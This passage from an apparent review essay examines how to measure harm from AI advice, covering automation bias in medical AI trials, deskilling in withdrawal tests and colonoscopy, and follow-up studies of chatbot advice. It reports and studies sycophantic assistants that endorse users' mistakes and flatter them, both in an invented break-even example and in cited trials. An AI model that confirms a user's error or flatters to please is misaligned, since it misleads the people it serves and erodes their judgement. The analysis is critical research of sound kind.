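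Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Someone who ignores all advice does the reverse.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User starts right** | In neither ratio | Relative self-reliance |
| **User starts wrong** | Relative AI reliance | In neither ratio |

Leaving out the top left cell does little harm, since the user and the advice are both right there. The bottom right cell contains every case where an assistant tells a mistaken user she is right.

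### When the assistant repeats the user's mistake

If the true break-even figure is 60 customers and the assistant endorses the woman's estimate of 40, her weight of advice is (final − 40) / (40 − 40), which is undefined. The measure is hardly more useful when the advice almost matches her estimate. If the assistant says 41 and she later raises her estimate to 50 on her own, her weight of advice is 10. Researchers often cap such values at 1, which would record her as having fully adopted the advice.

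Rosbach and colleagues use a version of the formula that always stays between 0 and 1:

|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This also fails when the advice equals the initial answer. Anyone who changes her answer scores exactly 0.5, however far she moves. Anyone who keeps it scores 0/0 and drops out of the analysis, though she is the person the assistant may have harmed. This hardly mattered in their experiment, where 549 of the 560 cases remained after they dropped those in which all three numbers were identical. An AI that has only seen the image seldom gives exactly the expert's percentage, but an assistant that has been given the user's estimate could match it every time.

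An example shows how much the ratios can miss. Suppose users start out wrong in 40 of 100 cases, and the assistant agrees with them in 30 of those. Without the assistant, they would have rechecked their reasoning and fixed 10 of the 30, but its agreement reassures them and they fix none. These numbers and the others below are invented.

| | Cases | Right at the end with the assistant | Right at the end without it |
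|---|---|---|---|
| User right, assistant agrees | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| User right, assistant wrongly disagrees | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| User wrong, assistant corrects | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| User wrong, assistant agrees | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **67** | **73** |

With the assistant, users' accuracy rises from 60% to 67%, but they would have reached 73% on their own. The ten lost corrections more than account for the difference. A study without a no-AI control group would miss them, and its results would look good: accuracy improves, relative AI reliance (8/10) and relative self-reliance (4/5) are both 80%, and the switch rate of only 9% looks like healthy independence. The control group also needs a real chance to recheck its answers, which Conlon and Schwardmann's barely had.

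Even a good control group would show only the 6-point total, because the ten lost corrections are partly offset by what the assistant gets right. To isolate the lost corrections, we need to know which people in the control group the assistant would have agreed with. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study that collected similar information. The software suggested a diagnosis in every consultation but displayed it to only one group of physicians. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who could not.

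A researcher without the hidden suggestions might have attributed all 29 errors to the AI, even though about 40% of physicians would have made the same mistake anyway. The remaining 16-point gap is suggestive but not statistically significant (p = 0.09). To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, the study would have needed roughly 140 consultations with wrong suggestions in each group, nearly three times as many as it had.

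The same method would work for agreement. An evaluator could record everyone's first answer, generate the assistant's reply to each, and show the reply to half of the users. The evaluator could then compare the two groups on the cases where the assistant endorsed a wrong answer. In the invented example, users who saw the reply would correct 0 of 30 wrong answers, compared with 10 of 30 for users who didn't. This works for only one reply at a time, because in a longer conversation the user's second message depends on having read the first reply.

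### Physicians given wrong advice

Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "false confirmation error" for the blind spot, where a physician and an AI agree and both are wrong. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy in medical decision making* keeps that category and adds another, in which both are right and the physician then switches to a wrong diagnosis. That happened in 3.9% of cases in the reply's data. People evidently abandon right answers for reasons other than bad advice, so a study that blames the AI for every such change will overcount the changes the AI caused.

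The cleanest test of bad advice in Sánchez's review is a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model as they wished. One group got the model's ordinary suggestions. For the other group, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. Sánchez reports the direction of the effect but not its size, and points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it shows only that wrong advice is worse than ordinary advice.

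Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert, so physicians may be no more easily misled by machines than by people.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in all four cells of the table. The researchers built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and displays the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

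When CORA was right and the physician's first answer was wrong, the physician corrected it in 110 of 171 decisions (64%). When CORA was wrong and the physician's first answer was right, the physician kept it in 31 of 48 decisions (65%) and changed it in 17. In six other decisions, the physician dropped a right answer that CORA had supported, which brought the total number of harmful changes to 23.

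Physicians who thought that at least one source supported a wrong answer from CORA gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. These numbers are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the wrong answers that looked well supported may also have been more plausible.

The ratios leave out decisions in which the physician and CORA were both wrong. Physicians started wrong in 215 decisions, and CORA was right in 171 of those, which leaves 44. None of the 44 ended right, since all 110 corrections came when CORA was right. CORA had presumably chosen a different wrong option in some of them, so they are not all cases of agreement. The physicians might not have corrected any of the 44 alone either. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate CORA's effect from that of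 simply thinking again, and the same limitation means the study can't show how many corrections CORA prevented.

### Overturned verdicts in pathology

The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* estimated the percentage of tumour cells, but pathologists often need to know only whether a sample contains enough of them for a genetic test. Rosbach and colleagues used the 25% threshold for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist wrongly places a sample above that threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

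In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold after being on the other side without it. The AI was right in 29 of these. In the other 38, the expert went from a right verdict to a wrong one, which Rosbach and colleagues report as an automation bias rate of 7%. Some of these 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, but there was no second unaided session to show how often experts change sides on their own.

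By this count the AI misled people more often than it corrected them. Yet their estimates got closer to the truth, with the average error falling from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. Both results can be true. Moving from 60% to 50% when the truth is 45% cuts the error by 10 points without crossing the threshold. Moving from 26% to 24% when the truth is 27% adds only 2 points of error but crosses the threshold, making a correct verdict wrong.

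Counting reversals also doesn't show how bad they are. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown, and there were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without. But the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tried to measure false confirmation directly in an earlier paper on the same experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's own estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 when it was close to the expert's wrong estimate and wrong in the same direction, and 0.43 when it was far from the expert's estimate. They conclude that experts favour advice that confirms their errors.

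This evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysis included only cases in which the final estimate was wrong, which excluded anyone who recovered from a false confirmation. It is also hard to tell statistically which estimate the expert was following when the two are nearly the same. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study by Rosenbacke of physicians judging the risk of repeated ear infections. Almost none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. The study shows how common false confirmation can be, but not how many of the physicians would have changed their minds without any AI advice.

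### Twelve errors as 0.2%, 10% or 35%

A harm rate depends heavily on its denominator. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with an AI's prediction and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. In 12 of the 5,264 readings with the AI, the pathologist gave the AI's wrong answer to a case they diagnosed correctly without it, which the paper calls "strict erroneous-AI adoption harm".

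Twelve out of 5,264 readings is 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, and in most of the others it couldn't have misled anyone. Among the 120, the rate is 10%. In 86 of those 120, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and so had no correct answer to give up. This kind of harm was possible in the remaining 34 readings, and it happened in 12 of them, or 35%. Chanda and colleagues' figures allow the same calculation.

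| Right answers lost after wrong advice, as a share of | Guo and colleagues | Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions with the AI | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | 17 of 736 (2.3%) |
| Decisions in which the AI was wrong | 12 of 120 (10%) | 17 of 92 (18%) |
| Those in which the person was right without it | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

The lung system looks ten times safer than CORA in the first row mostly because it was more accurate. It was wrong in 2.3% of readings, while CORA was wrong in 12.5%. The last row suggests that their users were about equally likely to give up a right answer when the AI contradicted it. The exact match is partly luck, since the 95% confidence interval for Chanda and colleagues' figure runs from about 22% to 49%.

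A hospital deciding whether to buy the lung system needs the first row, because it wants to know how many patients will suffer. The last row is more useful to someone asking what would happen if the system got worse, or if staff used it on cases unlike those in the trial.

Probably the fairest way to read the 120 wrong predictions is to compare how often pathologists were right with and without the AI. They were right in 34 of these readings without it and in 26 with it, so the wrong predictions led to a net loss of 8 correct diagnoses. Random changes from one session to the next tend to cancel out in this comparison, which also includes the harm done when the AI agrees with a pathologist's mistake. If a pathologist would have corrected a wrong first impression on a second look, the unaided reading records the corrected answer. If the AI's agreement prevented that second look, the reading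 with the AI records the mistake.

### The harms beside the gains

In the same trial, the AI raised accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%, a net gain of 445 correct diagnoses. All eight pathologists improved. They might have remembered cases from their first session, but the benefit was about as large when Guo and colleagues analysed only the first readings. In Chanda and colleagues' study, 37 of the 46 physicians improved and one got worse. The radiologists in the pilot study were right 65% of the time with AI suggestions and 61% without.

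The largest trial in Sánchez's review randomised 105,934 women in Swedish breast screening to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and standard reading found 5.0. The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that both the reader and the AI missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed cancers.

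The evidence of gains is therefore stronger than the evidence of harm, although Sánchez warns that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect benefits but seldom large enough to detect harms. This evidence also comes from systems that don't know what their users think. A screening program works from the image, so it agrees with a radiologist's mistake only when the image misleads both of them. In Guo and colleagues' trial, the AI was wrong in about 10% of the readings that the pathologist got wrong unaided. The invented assistant above, which is given the user's opinion first, agreed with 75% of the user's errors.

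The closest thing to a chatbot test in the review is a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians using GPT-4 scored so far below GPT-4 alone. The paper's proposed explanations are poor prompting, attachment to a first diagnosis and dismissal of correct suggestions. Another possibility is that some physicians told GPT-4 what they suspected and it agreed.

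## How is lost skill measured once the assistant is gone?

Experiments on automation bias record the mistakes people make while they can see an AI's output. An assistant can also leave people less able to work alone, and researchers have to take the assistant away to measure that. In a withdrawal test, they compare people who have just lost an assistant with people who never had one.

### From pretest to removal

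A full withdrawal test has five steps:

1. Everyone solves a few problems alone, which shows how able they are at the start.
2. The researchers randomly assign each person to practise with or without the assistant.
3. Both groups practise on the same problems.
4. The researchers remove the assistant.
5. Both groups solve the same final problems alone.

The effect on skill is the difference between the two groups' average scores in the last step. Suppose two groups are learning to prepare cash-flow forecasts, with these invented scores:

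| | Pretest | Practice | Final test, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with the assistant | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Practised without it | 40% | 55% | 65% |

The assistant raised practice scores by 35 points. The first group, who used it, improved by 10 points between the pretest and the final test, but people who practised alone improved by 25, so the assistant's users gained 15 points less than they would have without it. Nobody in this example forgot anything, but a withdrawal test counts skill that people failed to gain along with skill they lost. Separating the two requires a pretest as hard as the final test.

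Practice scores are the wrong measure because they mix the person's ability with the assistant's. In an experiment with logic puzzles, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*) used people's speed during practice to predict their speed alone afterwards. The predictions overestimated the speed of people who had asked an AI for help and underestimated the speed of those who had not.

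### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three withdrawal tests with 1,222 people in the United States. The first used 15 fraction problems, from simple ones like 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step calculations. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems and lost it for the last three. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. The control group did all 15 problems alone. Participants in both groups could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

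| Final problems, done alone | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable because Liu and colleagues excluded far more people from the control group than from the AI group. They dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to make sure the rest could do basic fractions. But people with GPT-5 could solve three without knowing how to do fractions. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. Counting everyone removed as scoring zero on the final problems would bring both groups' averages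 to about 55%. That is the worst case, but people who couldn't solve three of 12 easy fraction problems probably would have scored close to zero.

Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems alone, and the researchers dropped people who got none right. This time they excluded about an eighth of each group. The gap in solve rates shrank to 6 points, or one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people who had used the AI. A gap that size is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). The difference in skipping was not significant (p = 0.24).

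The third experiment replaced fractions with reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test. The gap was 13 points, and it was still 11 when Liu and colleagues removed the AI group's two lowest scorers as a precaution. People who had used the AI also skipped significantly more questions. The counts are small, with roughly 20 skips in the AI group and two or three in the control group, and they include any answer given in under five seconds, which is too fast to have read the text.

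The evidence on persistence is weaker than the evidence on performance, though the paper's title gives them equal weight. Skipping differed significantly in two experiments, and one of them had the exclusion flaw. Persistence and performance also overlap, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In the reading experiment, extra skipping could account for up to 7 of the 13 points.

People may have given up because they were annoyed at losing the AI, or because they had nothing to gain by trying. In the later experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the control group a sidebar too and then removed it, but that sidebar held only worked examples or general tips, which people would miss less than GPT-5. One of the three final fraction problems had already appeared in the practice set. Someone who had worked it out the first time had an advantage over someone who had copied the answer, even if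 both were equally good at fractions.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, the AI group reported how they had used GPT-5. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, which they worked on without the AI. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%.

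People chose for themselves how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may simply be more diligent, so the results don't establish that asking for answers harms skill while asking for hints is safe. People in the AI group who never used it beat the control group by 12 points. Neither they nor the control group had used AI, so they were presumably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The pretest didn't reveal this, probably because it had only three easy problems. Because some of the strongest people in the AI group never used the AI, the rest would probably have scored below the control group even if GPT-5 had no effect.

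Researchers have to assign different kinds of help to find out whether the kind matters. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in a field experiment on high school mathematics, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better during practice but worse later without it. Another version of the tutor had guardrails meant to make students learn. The guardrails "largely avoided" the harm, according to *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, while Liu and colleagues say the harm was "partially mitigated".

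People can also learn more with AI help than with no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. So AI assistance does not always cause the harm that Liu and Bastani found. That harm depends at least partly on whether the assistant does the work that the person would have learned from.

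### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a skill that their participants didn't yet have. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Then, without AI, everyone took a 14-question quiz on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

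The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (d = 0.74, p = 0.01) and was not significantly faster. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, slightly more than the 15 implied by 4.15 out of 27. With 26 people in each group, the true d could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The experimenters also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged people to delegate the tasks to the AI.

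The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The researchers also grouped the AI users by how they had worked. Average scores ranged from 24% for people who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code to 86% for people who had it write code and then asked questions until they understood it. Each group had only two to seven people, and participants chose how they worked. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the experiment shows AI lowered the average score, but the comparison between working styles is only descriptive.

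People in withdrawal tests may also use AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings only brought this down to about 25%. The team switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues, who also recruited online, asked people not to use other tools. Their experiments probably understate the harm if some of the control group used AI during practice, but they overstate it if more of the control group than the AI group cheated on the final problems.

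### Charging for help with logic puzzles

Wu and colleagues varied the price of AI help rather than telling people how much to use. The 124 people in their analysis solved puzzles in which they put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again. One condition offered no help. In the other two, people could click to reveal the correct position of one object, which cost 0.1 points in one condition and 0.18 in the other. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money.

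The results are in the order we would expect if cheap help slows learning. From the first phase to the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, people with expensive help by 1.66, and people with cheap help by 1.32. But the statistical support is weak. Even in a one-sided test, which checks only for harm, a difference this large between the no-AI and cheap-help groups would occur nearly one time in ten if cheap help had no effect. About 40% of the people who could buy help never did, which would have diluted any effect.

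Accuracy in the final phase was practically the same in all three groups, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had none. Two features of the design may explain why the harm was milder than in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The AI revealed one position at a time instead of the whole answer, and people earned money for solving the final puzzles, so they had a reason to keep trying.

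Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent more of the AI phase working before asking for help, while the number of requests made no difference. This finding has the same weakness as the split between answers and hints, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to work alone for longer.

### Colonoscopy without the software

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared only colonoscopies done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

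Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided procedures (226 of 795) before the assistant was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterward, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89).

This is a before-and-after comparison, with no control group of endoscopists who never had the software. The drop could have been caused by anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the season, the workload or the patients. Once the software arrived, staff may also have chosen different patients to examine without it. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences the centres recorded.

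A change in the mix of patients could greatly affect how often endoscopists find polyps. In Norwegian data from a later trial, they found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. If 15% of a clinic's patients came from the second group instead of the first, its overall rate would be 6 percentage points lower.

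*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and counted procedures with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before | With AI | After removal |
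|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group got significantly worse. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after the assistant was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). This rules out a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. However, the two studies counted different things.

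The studies also differed in that the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once people stop using the AI. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never came to depend on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The inexperienced group's results are hard to interpret because nearly a year and a half passed, on average, between the first phase and the last. Ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss, and this trial had no control group either.

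Endoscopists on a Japanese team worked both with and without AI for three years, much as the Polish endoscopists had, and the team found that their unaided detection held up. In *Reply to Henry and East*, they say that the endoscopists with the highest detection rates kept their improved performance without the software. They also cite a study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025) in which trainees who started out with AI did better in later colonoscopies. None of these studies randomly assigned endoscopists to have the software or not. Budzyń and two colleagues, replying to letters about their study, called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

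### When is a lost skill a harm?

Suppose the Polish drop is real. Whether patients are worse off depends on how often endoscopists work without the software. If u is the share of procedures done without it, the overall change in detection is

(1 − u) × gain with AI − u × loss without AI

In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the software raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 points. Set against the 6.0-point loss in Poland, this gain means patients benefit overall unless endoscopists do more than 71% of procedures without the software.

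Budzyń and colleagues point out that this gain may be inflated. If the endoscopists in such a trial have already lost some skill through using AI, the unaided group does worse than it once would have, which makes the software look better. If lost skill accounts for 6 of the 14.4 points, the threshold falls to 58%. For endoscopists who gain nothing from the software, like the experienced Norwegians, any loss of skill makes patients worse off.

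If the tool is always available, u is zero and the loss seems not to matter. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, make a similar argument using calculators, which they say freed mathematicians for harder problems. They expect medicine to go the same way, and argue that deskilling will become a legitimate concern only when AI can do whole tasks without supervision. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. An endoscopist who trusts the software to spot adenomas might spend less effort watching each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They don't consider this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the software is missing or wrong,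 for example by scheduling regular work without it.

The calculator comparison works best for tools that people don't need to check. Software that marks adenomas misses some, and the endoscopist has to find those unaided. So the gain with AI may depend on the skill that is fading. The trial measured an aided rate of 54.8% with endoscopists as skilled as they were then, and that rate may fall if their own vigilance declines. The same worry applies to Shen and Tamkin's result, since programmers have to find the bugs in code that an AI writes.

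Eye-tracking evidence also raises doubts about reallocation. In another letter in the same exchange, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite a study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image with AI assistance. One might expect their eyes to travel farther if the software were freeing them to inspect the bowel more fully.

Beginners are a harder case because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. Oettl and colleagues call the failure to develop a skill in the first place "never-skilling", and despite their optimism they consider it a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling. They also argue that AI can improve trainees' skills, citing a study in which radiology residents scored lung disease more accurately when they used an AI tool. But better accuracy with the tool, like the 90% in the invented example, is weak evidence of what the residents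 could do alone.

Some skills matter because other skills build on them. Liu and colleagues accept that a calculator can do fractions, but argue that a child who never learns them can't go on to algebra. An adult who already knows algebra could forget how to divide fractions with little harm. Both would get the same score on a withdrawal test, so the test can measure how much skill is missing but not how much its absence matters.

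### Answers are not agreement

These experiments tested the effects of giving people answers, hints or, in colonoscopy, markings on a screen, but not the effects of agreeing with them. The woman with the shop did her own thinking and an assistant approved of it, so a finding about people who let GPT-5 do their fractions may not apply to her.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for their results, which lead to different predictions about agreement. One is that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels like more effort. Agreement shouldn't have this effect when the user still does the task herself. The other is that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. An assistant that approves of bad work could do similar damage by hiding a person's mistakes from her. Encouragement might also make people try harder.

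*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that frequent praise may make users less sceptical and less likely to check facts, but it doesn't test this. The nearest thing to evidence in the withdrawal tests is the group of programmers who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code and then scored 24% on the quiz. But there were only four of them, they may have been struggling from the start, and the AI was repairing their code as well as approving it.

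A sycophancy study by Naveed and Fain came close to this question but did not measure lost skill. Participants wrote emails with assistants that varied in how much they agreed, and each final draft was checked for genuine effort before it could be submitted. This check kept careless work out of the data, but it would also have hidden any drop in effort caused by the assistant.

No study discussed here has measured whether validation makes people check less or put in less effort later. A withdrawal test could measure this if it were changed so that people worked out their own answers during practice and the assistant either approved of those answers or commented neutrally on them. Once the assistant was gone, the researchers would give everyone work containing planted mistakes and record how long they spent checking it and how many mistakes they found.

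## How can consequences be measured weeks later?

A withdrawal test, which can be over in an hour, can't show how the woman's five-year lease works out. To learn how her conversations with the assistant affected her life, researchers would have to contact her again once she had had time to act on them, and contact a comparison group at the same time. They would also have to decide which downstream outcomes to ask about. These are things that happen to the user after the conversation, and there are at least six kinds.

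| Outcome | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | One question some weeks later | People misremember, or give the answer they think the researchers want. Following good advice is no harm. |
| Result obtained, such as savings left or a job found | Months or years of waiting, and often access to records | Sound plans sometimes fail and poor ones sometimes work. |
| Well-being | The same questionnaires before and after | Many other things affect it, and people can feel fine after a bad decision. |
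| Regret | A short questionnaire after the choice | People regret sound decisions, and the answer depends on when the researchers ask. |
| Relationships | Repeated surveys or daily diaries | People's feelings about their friends can change while they see them just as often. |
| Later choices on new problems | A second session with fresh tasks for everyone | The tasks may not resemble the decisions people face at home. |

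The woman wanted above all to protect her savings, so they would be the most informative outcome in her case. But one shop's accounts depend too much on luck to show much about the effect of a few conversations. Averaging over many people removes the luck but requires a much larger study. Her later choices on new problems would instead measure how well she judges plans in general. If the conversations made her worse at this, she should do worse than a comparison group on a new plan some weeks later, even if her shop happens to thrive.

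The main results of the four randomised trials below concern advice, well-being and relationships. None of them concerns whether a decision turned out well.

### People followed the advice but felt no better

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial with 2,302 British adults (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine versions. Eight gave advice on the person's problem and differed in whether their instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete actions or included personal details about the user. In the ninth, the control, people chatted about a hobby or interest.

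Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The chatbot also gave advice about hobbies, with roughly two suggestions in every five replies. Giving it access to personal details raised the share who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed advice about health more often (73.0%) than advice about careers (64.8%).

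Nobody checked whether people had done what they said they did. If both groups exaggerated equally, the 16-point gap between them would still be accurate, even though both percentages were too high. But if people feel more obliged to report acting on advice about their health than on a tip about board games, the real gap would be smaller.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't rely on the advice less when more is at stake, which is slightly stronger than their data support. They used a language model to rate the stakes and estimated that people followed advice less when the stakes were higher, though the interval (−0.17 to 0.01) just included zero. Still, more than 60% of people said they had followed advice rated as high-stakes.

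The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score, with each unit roughly one standard deviation. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At follow-up the difference was 0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04), and both groups were about where they had started. Between 6% and 8% of people in every version had become noticeably more depressed or anxious.

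Among people who got advice about their problem, those who followed it had gained 0.11 more in well-being by the follow-up than those who ignored it. The control group also showed that this difference isn't good evidence that the advice helped, because the same comparison among people who got advice about hobbies gave 0.17. People who are ready to change something in their lives probably both follow advice and start to feel better, whatever the advice is about.

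### What the clean transcripts leave open

Luettgau and colleagues also screened every message. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rated examples of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful), and the team trained a small language model on the ratings. During the trial, this model flagged suspicious messages, and the software replaced them before anyone saw them. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one such message.

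The transcripts showed almost no problems, and three-quarters of people said they had followed the advice, yet it left them no happier than a chat about hobbies did. This is good evidence that a transcript without problems does not show that the user benefited.

Average well-being at follow-up was no worse either, so the contrast doesn't show that harm went unseen in the clean transcripts. It also doesn't show that talking to an AI is useless, because everyone in the trial talked to one. If a friendly conversation on any subject helps a little, both groups got that help, and measuring it would have required a group that had no conversation.

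Well-being is also a poor measure of whether a decision was sound. Someone who took good advice to have a lump examined might be anxious three weeks later, while someone who took bad advice to resign might be elated. Three weeks may also be too soon to measure the effect. Levitt found that quitting a job made people happier six months after the coin toss.

The average could not have revealed rare harm either. If the filter had been off and each of those 22 people had lost a full standard deviation of well-being, the average over everyone would have fallen by less than 0.01. The 0.09% is also less reliable than it looks. The professionals' ratings agreed only slightly to fairly (0.11 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers dropped the examples on which raters differed most before training the model. The model's 96% accuracy is for telling clearly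 safe advice from clearly harmful advice, which leaves out cases in between, such as advice that encourages someone a little too much.

The trial offers only weak evidence that a chatbot's sycophancy affects whether people follow its advice. Luettgau and colleagues had a language model score each conversation for sycophancy, and the overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice. When they split the score into parts, they found that people followed the advice more often when the chatbot flattered them more. But they ran that analysis after seeing the data, and they had not assigned anyone to be flattered, so people who were keener on the chatbot from the start may have drawn more flattery from it.

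### Three weeks with an agreeing assistant

One of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* lasted three weeks and randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. People with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. The no-AI group only filled in surveys at the start and end.

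Participants chose from a list of 16 topics, each about something possibly unwise that they were doing or considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. An assistant that agreed with them therefore had a fair chance of doing harm. The effects would probably be smaller for someone who mostly asks an assistant about spreadsheets.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
|---|---|
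| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20) |
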